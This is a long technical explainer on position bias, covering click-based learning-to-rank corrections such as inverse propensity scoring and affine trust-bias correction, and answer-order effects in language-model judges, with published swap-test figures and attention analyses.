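The correction removes bias but adds noise. Suppose a document has a relevance of 0.5. At a rank that users always examine, each view gives a value of 0 or 1. At a lower rank with a propensity of 0.12, a view gives 8.3 (1/0.12) about 6% of the time and 0 otherwise. Both average 0.5, but the variance is 0.25 at the first rank and about 3.9 at the lower one, so the lower rank needs about sixteen times as many views for an equally precise estimate. With few clicks, the uncorrected system in the Yahoo simulation outperformed the corrected one.

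A common remedy is clipping, which sets a minimum propensity. With a minimum of 0.3, a click at the rank with propensity 0.12 counts for 3.3 instead of 8.3. The document's estimated relevance then averages 0.2 instead of 0.5, but it fluctuates far less. A minimum of 1 removes the correction. Joachims and colleagues chose the minimum by testing different values on held-out clicks, and clipping improved the results on small data sets.

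Clipping works partly because overestimating a propensity does much less harm than underestimating it. Suppose the true propensity is 0.1, so the correct weight is 10. An estimate of 0.2 gives a weight of 5, which is half the correct weight but closer to it than the weight of 1 that the document would get without correction. Any overestimate leaves the result somewhere between no correction and the right one, and it reduces the noise. An estimate of 0.05 gives a weight of 20, which doubles the document's apparent relevance. The bias then favours low-ranked documents, and a single mistaken click has twice the effect it would have at the correct weight. The weight also grows without limit as the estimate approaches zero.

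Joachims and colleagues saw this asymmetry in their simulations, and Ai and colleagues found another form of it. Ai and colleagues estimated propensities from simulated users with one level of position bias, then trained on clicks from users with a different level. The correction still helped when the new users were more biased than the old ones, but it did worse than no correction when they were much less biased. A search company could have this problem if it changes its page layout and keeps using propensities estimated from the old one. Dual learning avoided most of the problem by re-estimating propensities during training.

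### When users trust the ranking

Like the click models, inverse propensity scoring assumes that rank affects only what users look at. If the students in the eye-tracking study favoured the top result out of trust, correcting for examination alone will leave much of the bias in place.

Agarwal, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Addressing Trust Bias for Unbiased Learning-to-Rank*, added trust to the position-based model. After examining a result at rank k, the user clicks with probability t_k if it is relevant and f_k if it isn't:

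P(click on d at rank k) = e_k × [t_k × r_d + f_k × (1 − r_d)]

The ordinary model is the special case where t_k is 1 and f_k is 0. Trust bias means these two probabilities change with rank.

Agarwal and colleagues fitted the model to searches in Gmail and Google Drive. Users clicked nearly every relevant result they examined, at any rank, but clicks on irrelevant results were far more common near the top. The model's estimates of how often people examine lower results were also higher than the ordinary model's, which fits the eye-tracking evidence better. They had to use expectation-maximization because swapping results shows how clicks change with rank but not how many clicks were mistakes.

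Their correction multiplies each weight by the estimated chance that a clicked result at that rank is relevant, which lowers the value of clicks at the top. They tested it live on Gmail, with about 100 million queries for each version. Compared with propensities from swaps, it raised the click-through rate by 0.33% (±0.28), while ordinary propensities from expectation-maximization raised it by 0.26% (±0.40). Only the first gain is statistically significant, but the two are too close to show that modelling trust made the difference.

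A year later, Vardasbi, Oosterhuis and de Rijke (2020), in *When Inverse Propensity Scoring does not Work*, proved that no set of fixed weights can remove trust bias, except in an unlikely special case. Suppose users examine both of the top two results and click every relevant one. They also click 60% of the irrelevant results at rank 1 and 30% of those at rank 2. Two equally relevant documents should come out equal, but the weight this requires depends on how relevant they are:

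| Relevance of both documents | Clicks per view at rank 1 | Clicks per view at rank 2 | Weight needed at rank 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 2.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 1.23 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A weight of 2 is right for two irrelevant documents. For two documents with a relevance of 0.5, it gives the lower one a score of 1.30 and the upper one 0.80, so the lower one ranks first although both are equally relevant. Choosing the right weight would require already knowing the relevance. The exception is when trust raises clicks on relevant and irrelevant results by the same factor, which includes the constant error rates that Joachims and colleagues had shown to be harmless.

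The trouble is that trust adds clicks as well as scaling them. The formula for the click probability can be rewritten as:

P(click on d at rank k) = α_k × r_d + β_k

where α_k = e_k × (t_k − f_k) and β_k = e_k × f_k. The second term is the rate at which even a useless document gets clicks. Multiplying by a weight can undo α_k but can't remove β_k. Vardasbi and colleagues therefore subtract first and then divide. If c is 1 for a click and 0 for no click, each view of a document counts for:

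(c − β_k) / α_k

On average this equals (α_k × r_d + β_k − β_k) / α_k, which is r_d. They call it an affine correction because it multiplies by one number and adds another. In the example, α is 0.4 and β is 0.6 at rank 1, so 0.80 clicks per view becomes (0.80 − 0.60)/0.4 = 0.5. At rank 2, α is 0.7 and β is 0.3, so 0.65 clicks per view becomes (0.65 − 0.30)/0.7, which is also 0.5.

Unlike inverse propensity scoring, this correction also uses views without a click. In the example, a click counts for 1 at either rank, but a missing click counts for −1.5 at rank 1 and only −0.43 at rank 2. If people click most of the results they see at rank 1, a result they skip there is probably bad.

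In simulations with up to eight million clicks, the affine correction performed almost as well as a system trained on the true relevances when position bias was mild. Ordinary weighting and the correction by Agarwal and colleagues both levelled off at lower performance. With extreme position bias, the affine correction was still improving at the largest number of clicks simulated, but with fewer than about a million clicks it did no better than the others and sometimes slightly worse. It also worked when Vardasbi and colleagues estimated α and β from the same clicks, even though the estimates of α were fairly inaccurate. But the simulated users followed the trust-bias formula exactly, so the results do not show how well the correction works if real users behave differently.

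### Back to click models

Some recent work again fits the whole click model, now with neural networks. In the University of Amsterdam doctoral thesis *Advancing Neural Click Models for Unbiased Learning-to-Rank*, Hager (2026) examines two-tower models, in which one network scores the position and another scores how well the document matches the query. In the usual version, the two scores add up to the log-odds of a click.

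This is close to the approach that did badly in Google's email search, where the predictor couldn't separate the effect of the rank from that of the document. To separate them, Hager considers either randomizing the results or relying on documents with similar features that appear at different ranks. The thesis also uses inverse propensity weights inside click models, to compensate for the unequal exposure of documents when a model's assumptions about users are wrong. Hager's software library, CLAX, fits click models with gradient-based optimization, the step-by-step adjustment used to train neural networks, instead of expectation-maximization.

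## How strongly does answer order sway language-model judges?

Researchers can test whether answer order sways a language-model judge by running a swap test, in which the judge compares the same two answers twice, with their order reversed the second time. The judge normally keeps no memory between requests, so the first comparison doesn't affect the second. The same test doesn't work on search users, because they remember the results they have already seen.

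### The first swap tests

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators*, used GPT-4 and ChatGPT to judge answers to 80 questions. ChatGPT and Vicuna-13B, a small open chatbot, had each answered every question, and the judge scored both answers out of ten. GPT-4 favored the first answer, with Vicuna winning 51.3% of the comparisons when its answer came first and 23.8% when it came second. ChatGPT favored the second answer much more strongly, and Vicuna's win rate rose from 2.5% in first place to 82.5% in second. The prompt had told both judges not to let the order affect their verdicts.

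A month later, Zheng and colleagues made the test harder. They had GPT-3.5 answer each of 80 questions twice, so that the two answers were very similar, and asked three judges to compare each pair in both orders.

| Judge | Same verdict in both orders | Favoured the first answer | Favoured the second answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-v1 | 23.8% | 75.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 46.2% | 50.0% | 1.2% |
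| GPT-4 | 65.0% | 30.0% | 5.0% |

The remaining verdicts were in the wrong format. These rates are high partly because even people sometimes couldn't tell the answers apart. When the two answers were identical, the judges always called a tie.

Claude-v1's preference for the first answer came partly from the names in the prompt, which called the answers "Assistant A" and "Assistant B". When Zheng and colleagues renamed them, the share of cases in which Claude-v1 favoured the first answer fell from 75.0% to 11.2%, and the model then favoured the second answer in 28.7% of cases.

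GPT-3.5, the model behind the ChatGPT judge, also favoured the second answer in Wang and colleagues' study but the first in Zheng and colleagues' study. The studies used different answers and prompts. Wang and colleagues asked for scores before an explanation, while Zheng and colleagues asked for the explanation first. Small changes to a prompt can reverse the preference. When Zheng and colleagues added three worked examples to their prompt, GPT-3.5 switched to favouring the second answer.

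*LLM Comparative Assessment* (2023) reports a similar effect in judges that compared machine-written summaries of news articles. A small Llama 2 model picked the first summary as more factually consistent 17% of the time with one prompt and 56% of the time with another. Each pair appeared in both orders, so an unbiased judge would have picked the first summary 50% of the time with either prompt.

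### How to measure an order effect

Suppose a judge compares n pairs of answers in both orders and always names a winner. In C of the pairs, the same answer wins both times. In F pairs, the judge picks whichever answer comes first, and in S pairs, whichever comes second. Most published measures combine these three counts:

position consistency = C / n

flip rate = (F + S) / n

preference fairness = (S − F) / n

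Wang and colleagues call the flip rate the conflict rate. Preference fairness comes from Shi and colleagues, whose longer formula simplifies to this one. The score runs from −1 for a judge that always picks the first answer to +1 for one that always picks the second.

Another common measure is the gap between the first answer's win rate and one half. A consistent pair gives the first position one win in two comparisons, a pair in F gives it two, and a pair in S gives it none. So:

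first answer's win rate = (C + 2F) / 2n

gap = (F − S) / 2n

Ignoring its sign, the gap is half the preference fairness score, and it can never exceed half the flip rate. Here are three invented judges, each of which compares 100 pairs:

| Judge | C | F | S | Position consistency | Preference fairness | First answer's win rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 70 | 30 | 0 | 0.70 | −0.30 | 65% | +0.15 |
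| Y | 70 | 15 | 15 | 0.70 | 0 | 50% | 0 |
| Z | 70 | 5 | 25 | 0.70 | +0.20 | 40% | −0.10 |

All three are equally inconsistent, but judge Y has no net lean because its flips cancel out. That could happen for two reasons. Judge Y may answer at random when it can't tell two answers apart, or it may favour the first answer on some pairs and the second on others. Repetition stability, which keeps the order fixed, helps to separate these explanations:

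repetition stability = average over pairs of (times the judge gave its most common verdict / times asked)

GPT-4-Turbo resembles judge Y. When Shi and colleagues tested it on MT-Bench, a set of 80 open-ended questions, it had a position consistency of 0.75 and a preference fairness of 0.02. Its repetition stability over three tries was 0.94. When one of the three tries differs from the others, stability for that pair of answers is 0.67, and two of the three pairings of tries disagree. The disagreement rate is therefore twice the shortfall in stability, so two tries at the same prompt disagree about 12% of the time. Swapping the answers changed the verdict 25% of the time, about twice as often. Randomness explains some of the inconsistency, but order also seems to push GPT-4-Turbo towards the first answer on some pairs and towards the second on others.

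### Close calls

Shi and colleagues collected over 150,000 evaluations from their 15 judges. Besides MT-Bench, they used DevBench, a set of software design tasks. On each benchmark they compared every answer with a fixed baseline, which was Vicuna-13B's answer on MT-Bench and a human's on DevBench.

On MT-Bench, position consistency ranged from 0.57 for Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.0 Pro to 0.82 for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The two most consistent judges had almost no net lean towards either position on MT-Bench, but both had a larger one on DevBench. Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from 0.01 to 0.22, a lean towards the second answer, and GPT-4 went from 0.02 to −0.13, a lean towards the first.

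The largest change was in a supplementary test of Llama 4 Scout, whose consistency was 0.79 on MT-Bench but 0.12 on DevBench. On DevBench, it picked the second answer in both orders on nearly nine pairs in ten, and its preference fairness was 0.88. Its repetition stability there was still 0.98.

Four judges also chose the best of three answers, with each answer appearing once in each position. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's consistency fell from 0.82 with two answers to 0.67 with three, and GPT-3.5-Turbo's fell from 0.70 to 0.34. Some decline is inevitable because three verdicts have to agree instead of two, but GPT-3.5-Turbo's was much steeper than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's.

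Shi and colleagues found that order matters most when the answers are close in quality. Apart from the identity of the judge, the quality gap between answers was the best predictor of position consistency. Answer length added very little.

Part of this relationship comes from how they measured quality, because low consistency by itself produces a small quality gap. They defined the gap as the distance between a model's win rate and 50%, based the win rate on the judges' own verdicts, and counted every inconsistent pair as a tie. If a judge is consistent on only 40% of pairs, the other 60% count as ties, so the win rate must fall between 30% and 70% and the gap can't exceed 20 percentage points.

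In the 2023 studies, answer order swayed GPT-4 less when the models being compared clearly differed in ability. When GPT-4 compared answers from GPT-3.5 and LLaMA-13B, a model with no training as a chatbot, it gave the same verdict in both orders on 98.8% of pairs. When it compared GPT-3.5 with Claude-v1, it did so on only 67.5%. In the study by Wang and colleagues, swapping the order changed GPT-4's verdict on 46.3% of pairs for Vicuna against ChatGPT, but on only 5.0% for Vicuna against Alpaca-13B, a weaker chatbot that lost 92.5% of the comparisons in either order.

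A judge's lean toward the first answer can be just as strong when the answers differ a lot in quality, but it changes fewer verdicts. For example, suppose a judge adds 0.5 to the log-odds of whichever answer comes first. If two answers are equally good, each wins 62% of the time in first place and 38% in second, a difference of 24 percentage points. If one answer leads by 3 on the log-odds scale, it wins 97% of the time in first place and 92% in second, a difference of only 5 points. The same judge will therefore look more biased on a benchmark full of close pairs.

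The subject of the question matters too, perhaps for the same reason. Zheng and colleagues found that verdicts were consistent on 86% of pairs for maths and coding questions, but on 42% for writing and 36% for the humanities. However, the judges were often confidently wrong about maths, so consistent verdicts weren't necessarily accurate.

### Audits from 2026

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges from nine providers in March and April 2026, collecting about 541,000 judgments. On MT-Bench, the gap between the first answer's win rate and one half ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. They reported the gap without its sign, so it doesn't show which position a judge favoured. They also measured flip rates for 17 of the judges, including these:

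| Judge | Gap, MT-Bench | Flip rate, MT-Bench | Flip rate, JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.004 | 0.038 | 0.022 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.013 | 0.137 | 0.196 |
| Minimax M2.7 | 0.020 | 0.181 | 0.156 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.038 | 0.035 | 0.020 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.041 | 0.123 | 0.164 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.047 | 0.127 | 0.380 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.057 | 0.077 | 0.253 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.083 | 0.114 | 0.105 |
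| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.125 | 0.122 | 0.219 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.192 | 0.189 | 0.367 |

Minimax M2.7 and Qwen 3 8B changed their verdicts about equally often on MT-Bench when the answers switched places. But Minimax's changes were split nearly evenly between favoring the first position and favoring the second, so the gap between the two would, on its own, make Minimax look almost unbiased.

The gaps are only a rough guide, so small differences between judges don't mean much. If a judge must always pick a winner and both measures use the same pairs, the gap can't exceed half the flip rate. But for Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the gap is slightly larger than the whole flip rate. Ties could explain this. MT-Bench allows them, and if a tie counts as a comparison the first answer didn't win, an unbiased judge that calls a tie 10% of the time will have a gap of 0.05.

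JudgeBench, where answers are objectively right or wrong, was harder for most judges, and the average flip rate rose from 0.099 on MT-Bench to 0.173. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the two judges that agreed most often with the correct labels, flipped less often on JudgeBench than on MT-Bench. This suggests that order has more influence when a judge can't tell which answer is better, whatever the subject.

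The two largest gaps belong to small, inexpensive models, and Norman and colleagues conclude that such models have the largest position bias. But GPT-5.4 had a larger gap than GPT-5.4-mini, and a larger one than GPT-4o (0.045), which OpenAI released almost two years earlier.

The audit also switched off or limited the reasoning that many of these models can do before answering. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that long reasoning nearly eliminated the effect of where information appeared in a prompt, and that models with fewer than 32 billion parameters were generally more biased. Those experiments tested the position of information and answer options, not the order of two answers being judged. In the tests by Shi and colleagues, o1-mini, an early reasoning model, still changed its verdict on 24% of MT-Bench pairs. Newer reasoning models may do better as judges,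 but the audit can't show whether they do.

The same judge can produce quite different figures on the same benchmark. Llama 3.3 70B's verdict flipped with answer order on 20% of MT-Bench pairs for Shi and colleagues and on 7.7% for Norman and colleagues. The two studies used different selections of pairs, and Shi and colleagues compared every answer with Vicuna's. They also used a setting that makes a model's output more random, while Norman and colleagues used the least random setting.

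Claude Haiku 4.5 is a more extreme case. Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *BayesJudge*, estimated an order-effect term for three judges that compared news summaries in both orders. Their coefficient, β, is half of this term, so the figures here are doubled:

| Judge | Order-effect term (log-odds) | First summary's win rate if quality is equal |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | −0.22 | 45% |
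| GPT-4o-mini | −1.14 | 24% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −4.70 | 1% |

The win rates leave out ties. All three estimates favour the summary shown second, but DeepSeek's is small enough to be consistent with no lean. The raw counts for Haiku 4.5 are just as lopsided. Among 908 pairs where its verdict changed with the order, it picked the summary shown second both times in 794 and the one shown first both times in one. The other 113 followed no clear pattern.

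In the audit by Norman and colleagues, the same model had a gap of only 0.041 and flipped on about one pair in eight. The tasks and the prompts both differed, so it isn't clear which was responsible. Either way, a low bias score on a standard benchmark is weak evidence that a judge will be unbiased on a new task. Finding out how much order matters in a particular evaluation requires running the swap test with that evaluation's questions and prompt.

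### The order of the options in a rubric

A judge that grades one answer at a time may still have a list of options in its prompt, because a typical scoring rubric describes what an answer must do to earn each score from 1 to 5. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* treats choosing a score as a multiple-choice question and tests whether judges favour options in certain positions on the list.

Judges give some scores more often than others, so if the scores were always listed in the usual order, a preference for the last place would look the same as a preference for high scores. The experiment therefore listed the scores in ten different orders for each answer. Five orders counted up, each from a different starting score (for example, 3, 4, 5, 1, 2), and five counted down in the same way. Each score appeared twice in every place, so a judge unaffected by order would pick each place 20% of the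 time.

Across four data sets, most of the six open-weight judges departed from the 20% expected if order had no effect, but not in the same direction. When grading news summaries, Gemma 3 27B chose the last option 31.4% of the time and the first 11.5%. GPT-OSS-20B chose the first 27.8% of the time and the last 16.8%. GPT-OSS-120B stayed close to 20% for both. Larger models weren't always less biased, since Gemma 3 12B was closer to 20% than the 27B version.

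These biases are smaller than the worst ones in pairwise judging. The strongest also kept the same direction across all four data sets, whereas pairwise biases often reversed between tasks. Even so, changing the order of the options changed which answer scored highest on 15% to 41% of prompts. When a single prompt asked for scores on several criteria, such as coherence and relevance, the order of the criteria also shifted the scores.

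### What reaches a reward model

Position bias can enter a reward model through its preference data, even though the model usually scores one answer at a time. Suppose a developer compares a new model with an old one, always shows the new model's answer first, and uses the judge that adds 0.5 to the first answer's log-odds. If the two answers are equally good, the new model's answer still wins 62% of the time. A reward model trained on these verdicts will learn to give extra points to whatever distinguishes the new model's answers, such as their tone or layout.

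Randomizing the order averages out this advantage, but the bias still makes real differences in quality look smaller. With the same judge, a true score gap of 0.8 between two answers looks like 0.75, but with a bias as strong as Claude Haiku 4.5's on news summaries, it looks like 0.03. Nearly every verdict then depends on the order, so the verdicts give the reward model almost no information about which answer was better.

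Some developers skip the separate reward model and train directly on scores from a judge with a rubric. The order of the rubric's options can then affect the reward.

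## Does the examination hypothesis explain order effects in language-model judges?

Under the examination hypothesis, low-ranked results lose clicks because people don't look at them. A language-model judge, however, processes both answers in full before it gives a verdict. The second answer may still have little influence on that verdict, in which case the judge would act much like a user who stopped at the first result. Swap tests can help show whether this happens, because a judge that sometimes ignores the second answer produces a different pattern of verdicts from one that weighs both but favours the first.

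### Skipping or leaning

Two small models with invented numbers illustrate the difference. In both, d is answer A's score minus answer B's, and σ(d) is the Bradley-Terry chance that A wins when order has no effect.

In the skipping model, the judge weighs both answers with probability e and otherwise picks whichever comes first:

P(A wins in first place) = e × σ(d) + (1 − e)

P(A wins in second place) = e × σ(d)

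Subtracting one line from the other leaves 1 − e, which does not depend on the quality gap. Swapping the answers therefore changes A's chance of winning by the same amount whether the two are equally good or far apart. This is the examination hypothesis applied to a pair of answers, with e as the propensity of the second place. A 2019 model called factorBT, which *OSCAR* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes, is similar. It treats crowd workers' choices as a mixture, some based on quality and others on a feature of the items.

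In the order-effect model, the judge always weighs both answers, and a constant b shifts the log-odds towards the one in first place:

P(A wins in first place) = σ(d + b)

P(A wins in second place) = σ(d − b)

R. R. Davidson and R. J. Beaver extended the Bradley-Terry model in this way in 1977. The same formula describes home advantage in sport, which multiplies a team's odds of winning by a fixed number. *Efficient LLM Comparative Assessment* (2024) adds a similar shift to comparisons by language models. *DIAL* (Cai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) gives each judge its own b, which is positive if the judge favours the first answer and negative if it favours the second.

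Here the change on swapping depends on the quality gap:

σ(d + b) − σ(d − b) = sinh(b) / (cosh(d) + cosh(b))

The functions sinh and cosh are the hyperbolic sine and cosine. Because cosh(d) is smallest when d is zero and grows rapidly in both directions, the change is largest for equal answers and shrinks as the difference between them grows.

The table uses e = 0.8 and b = 0.405. This value of b multiplies the first answer's odds by 1.5. When the answers are equally good, each parameter value gives a change of 20 percentage points.

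| Score gap | Skipping: A first | Skipping: A second | Change | Order effect: A first | Order effect: A second | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 40% | 20 | 60% | 40% | 20 |
| 1 | 78% | 58% | 20 | 80% | 64% | 16 |
| 2 | 90% | 70% | 20 | 92% | 83% | 9 |
| 3 | 96% | 76% | 20 | 97% | 93% | 4 |

In the bottom row, A would win 95% of the time if order had no effect. Under skipping, it still loses almost a quarter of its comparisons when it comes second, and no answer in second place can win more than 80%. Judges mostly give the same verdict when they get the same prompt twice, so these percentages make more sense as shares of many different pairs than as the odds for a single pair.

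The two models also require different corrections. Under the skipping model, dividing the second-place win rate by 0.8 recovers the true win rate, as inverse propensity scoring does for clicks. If the judge follows the order-effect model instead, the same division turns the 93% in the bottom row into an impossible 116%.

### What the swap tests show

When the two answers are swapped, the change in win rate equals the share of pairs on which the judge picks the first-listed answer in both orders, minus the share on which it picks the second-listed answer in both orders. Published counts can therefore be used to test the models.

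GPT-4's preference for the first answer amounts to a change of 25 points on Zheng and colleagues' pairs of very similar answers. The skipping model can match this with e = 0.75, but it then predicts that GPT-4 would also reverse its verdict on at least a quarter of pairs in which one answer is much better. When GPT-4 compared answers from GPT-3.5 with those from the much weaker LLaMA-13B, its verdict changed on only 1.2% of pairs.

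The 2023 test by Wang and colleagues gives a similar result. With GPT-4 as the judge, swapping the order of the answers changed Vicuna's win rate by 27.5 points against ChatGPT and not at all against the weaker Alpaca. The skipping explanation predicts a 27.5-point change in both cases. An order-effect term fitted to the ChatGPT comparison, with ties counted as losses, is about 0.61 and predicts a change of roughly 9 points against Alpaca, which is too high but much closer. The test had only 80 questions, and the calculation assumes that the gap in quality between the two answers was the same for every question, which it surely wasn't.

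Both are 2023 tests of GPT-4. Shi and colleagues found the same pattern across 15 judges, although part of it comes from how they measured quality.

*OSCAR* seems to offer much stronger support for the order-effect term. Liu and colleagues estimate each judge's sensitivity, meaning how far its log-odds move when the quality gap grows by one. They show that, for close pairs, leaving order out of the model shrinks this estimate to about 1 − D² times its correct value, where D is the judge's net preference for the first of two equally good answers. A judge that picks the first answer 60% of the time has a D of 0.2, so its estimated sensitivity should shrink to 96% of the correct value. Across 15 judges, the actual and predicted shrinkage had a correlation of 0.99.

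However, skipping predicts the same shrinkage. Suppose a judge skips, with e = 0.8. Near a tie, fitting a model without order gives 0.8 times the judge's true sensitivity, while fitting one with an order-effect term gives 1/1.2 times. The ratio of the first estimate to the second is 0.8 × 1.2 = 0.96 again. In general, the ratio is e × (2 − e) = 1 − (1 − e)² = 1 − D², since D = 1 − e. The match confirms that order matters and that the size of the effect is about right, but it doesn't distinguish the two models, because they differ only on lopsided pairs.

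Skipping is a weaker explanation for the direction of the bias. If a judge sometimes ignores the second answer, that can only bias it towards the first. This fits the average result in *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a benchmark that tested twelve judges in seven languages. On average, the judges chose the first answer in both orders on 15.0% of comparisons and the second in both orders on 4.2%. But GPT-5 favoured the second answer, choosing it in both orders on 6.1% of comparisons and the first on 1.0%.

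A reversed model, in which the judge sometimes ignores the first answer, would explain GPT-5's order effect but not GPT-4o-mini's, which changes direction between tasks. In *PRIMEAPE*, GPT-4o-mini favoured the first answer on 22.1% of comparisons and the second on 6.7%. In *The Coin Flip Judge* (2026), it chose the first answer in most of its verdicts on 21 of 29 questions. But it strongly favoured the second when Zhang and colleagues had it compare news summaries. For skipping to explain all three results, GPT-4o-mini would have to skip the end of some prompts and the beginning of others.

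The order-effect term b can be negative, so it can represent these reversals, but it doesn't explain them. Its value differs for every combination of judge, task and prompt, and the formula doesn't predict that value. The term describes how a given position bias shows up across close and lopsided pairs, but not what causes the bias.

Another result from *PRIMEAPE* counts against the explanation that judges simply fail to read the second answer. The judges compared each pair of answers on five criteria. On a scale where 1 means always picking the first answer and −1 always picking the second, they averaged +0.20 for relevance and +0.06 for naturalness. A judge that ignored the second answer ought to favour the first on both criteria. However, ties count as zero on this scale, so they may account for some of the difference.

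### Uneven attention over long inputs

The case for something like examination rests on how language models use long inputs. Nearly all of them are transformers, which process text as tokens (words or pieces of words). At each layer, attention weights set how much information one token receives from another. If the verdict depends more on one part of the prompt, an answer elsewhere in the prompt is at a disadvantage, somewhat like a search result low on the page.

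*Position Bias Correction Is Insufficient for One-Pass Attention Sorting* (Tang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the evidence. Nelson Liu and colleagues found in 2024 that models answer questions best when the relevant passage is at the beginning or end of a long input, and worse when it is in the middle (the "lost in the middle" effect). Other researchers traced this to attention weights that are high at both ends regardless of content. The first few tokens of an input also act as attention sinks, meaning that they receive a lot of attention even when they are meaningless.

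It's unclear how much of this applies to a judge. A comparison of two chatbot answers is usually far shorter than the inputs in these studies. The first tokens in a judge's prompt normally belong to the instructions, so an attention sink there gives no obvious advantage to the first answer. With only two answers, neither is clearly in the middle, and the amount of text before and after them determines which is nearer to a favoured end. This might be one reason why small changes to a prompt can reverse a judge's preference.

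Most language models use causal masking, which lets each token draw information only from the tokens before it, whatever the length of the input. The model therefore processes the first answer without information from the second, but can use the first when it processes the second. This asymmetry remains even if the verdict draws on both answers. Shi and colleagues cite methods that reduce position bias by altering causal masking, which suggests that it contributes to the bias. The asymmetry could favour the first answer, which might set the standard for the second, or it could favour the second, which the model can compare directly with the first.

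Tang and colleagues tested whether uneven attention is the whole problem, using a task in which the model had to find one relevant document among roughly 166. An existing method, attention sorting, measures how much attention each document gets and moves the documents with the most attention to the end of the prompt, where these models use them best. It repeats this several times. Tang and colleagues tried to get the same benefit from a single sort by first correcting the attention scores for position. They estimated how much attention an irrelevant document gets at each position, then either subtracted that estimate from each document's score or divided the score by it. Inverse propensity scoring uses a similar division to correct clicks.

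In one model with a strong bias toward the end of the prompt, a single uncorrected sort gave 47.2% accuracy, the corrected sort 55.8% and five rounds of sorting 70.7%. The correction closed only 37% of the gap between one uncorrected sort and five rounds, even though its settings had been tuned on the test questions. In a second model, a single uncorrected sort reached 94.8%, and the correction changed nothing. An automated research system ran these experiments and wrote most of the paper, which people then checked. The results cover two small models and one task, so they are suggestive at best, but they don't support the idea that position mainly scales how much of the text a model takes in.

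### Choosing among many candidates

A search page has ten results, but most judging prompts have only two answers. To test longer lists, Lin, Seth and colleagues (2026), in *Overwhelmed by Choice*, gave open-weight models a question and between 5 and 160 candidates, exactly one of which was correct. Accuracy fell steadily as the list grew, and the models increasingly picked candidates near the top. This also happened when the researchers reversed the numbering, so the models weren't just choosing low numbers.

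The longer prompt caused only a small part of the problem. When Lin and colleagues added up to 7,520 tokens of irrelevant text without changing the candidates, the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B rose slightly on a question-answering task and fell by 3.5 to 8.5 percentage points on a medical diagnosis task.

They then tested how often the models kept their initial choice when the correct answer became available. They removed the correct answer, recorded which wrong candidate the model chose, and put the correct answer back at different places in the list. The later the correct answer appeared, the more often the model chose the same wrong candidate again. The probability it gave to the correct answer also fell gradually as that answer moved down the list.

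This looks more like the cascade model, in which people stop once they find something good enough, than like skipping with a fixed probability. A judge could behave in a similar way with two answers. Suppose it reads A first and settles for it with probability t_A, and otherwise weighs both, and does the same with B when B comes first. The change in A's win rate on swapping is then:

t_A × (1 − σ(d)) + t_B × σ(d)

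If A is far better than B, σ(d) is close to 1, and the change is roughly t_B, the chance that the judge settles for the weak answer. Suppose the judge settles for a good answer 20% of the time and never for a poor one. The change is then 20 points for two equally good answers, but about 1 point for a good answer against a poor one with a gap of 3. Unlike fixed skipping, this version of the examination hypothesis can therefore explain why order matters mostly in close pairs.

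It still can't explain a judge that favours the second answer. It also predicts that order makes no difference between two equally poor answers, because the judge wouldn't settle for either, whereas the order-effect model predicts the same 20-point effect as for two good ones.

A transformer doesn't stop reading partway through its input, so "settling" can only mean that later text has less influence on the model's output. Lin and colleagues had models find a correct answer among dozens of wrong ones, which isn't quite judging, so the persistent early preference they saw may not carry over to comparisons of two long, reasonable answers.

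### Attention and gaze

Eye tracking was useful to search researchers because it measured looking separately from clicking. Attention weights are a poor substitute for it in language models, although they seem to offer the same separation and, unlike gaze, are available for every token.

If a model's attention worked like a searcher's gaze, the model should pick from the positions it attends to most. Lin and colleagues tested this with 80 candidates. Both Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-4-mini tended to pick early candidates, although Llama spread its attention fairly evenly across the list and Phi gave much more to the later candidates.

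Attention also seems to depend on how good the text is. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) compared two versions of Llama 3.1 8B as judges, one trained to follow instructions and one not. Both judges gave more attention to the answers from the instruction-trained version, and the paper suggests that this was because those answers were better. Each judge also gave more attention to its own answers than the other judge did. In the position-based model, researchers can divide out examination because it depends only on rank. If a judge attends more to an answer because it's better, dividing by attention would remove part of the quality the comparison was meant to measure. Gaze has a milder form of this problem, since people reading down a list are more likely to continue when the results so far are bad.

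A judge can use the content of an answer even when it gives most of the text little attention in reaching its verdict. Tokens at the end of the answer can collect information from the rest of it, and the verdict can then draw on those few tokens. Unlike a search user who never looked at a result, a judge that gave an answer little weight in its verdict could still quote from it if asked.

### Inside the judge

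Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*, changed attention rather than only measuring it. Each layer of a transformer has multiple attention heads, which separately collect information from other tokens. While the model was judging, the researchers switched off the heads that most influenced position bias. This reduced the gap between the two orders by 33% to 54%, whereas switching off randomly chosen heads reduced it by about 3%. Switching off heads picked using one benchmark also reduced the bias on others by 51%.

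These experiments intervene on the models, so they're better evidence about causes than attention weights are. They show that much of position bias passes through a small set of components, which behave similarly across data sets. They don't show what those components pass on. An attention head might bring more of the first answer's content to the verdict, which would resemble examination. Or it might mark an answer as first, which the model then counts in its favour, much like an order-effect term. Switching the head off would reduce the bias in either case.

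Around half of the gap or more remained after the heads were turned off. Mukherjee and Sitaram also traced how biased effects reach the verdict indirectly, and found that more passed through the feed-forward layers, which transform each token separately, than through attention heads (0.63 against 0.39, from separate calculations). This suggests that the bias is not only a failure to gather text, although the feed-forward layers work on what the heads have already collected.

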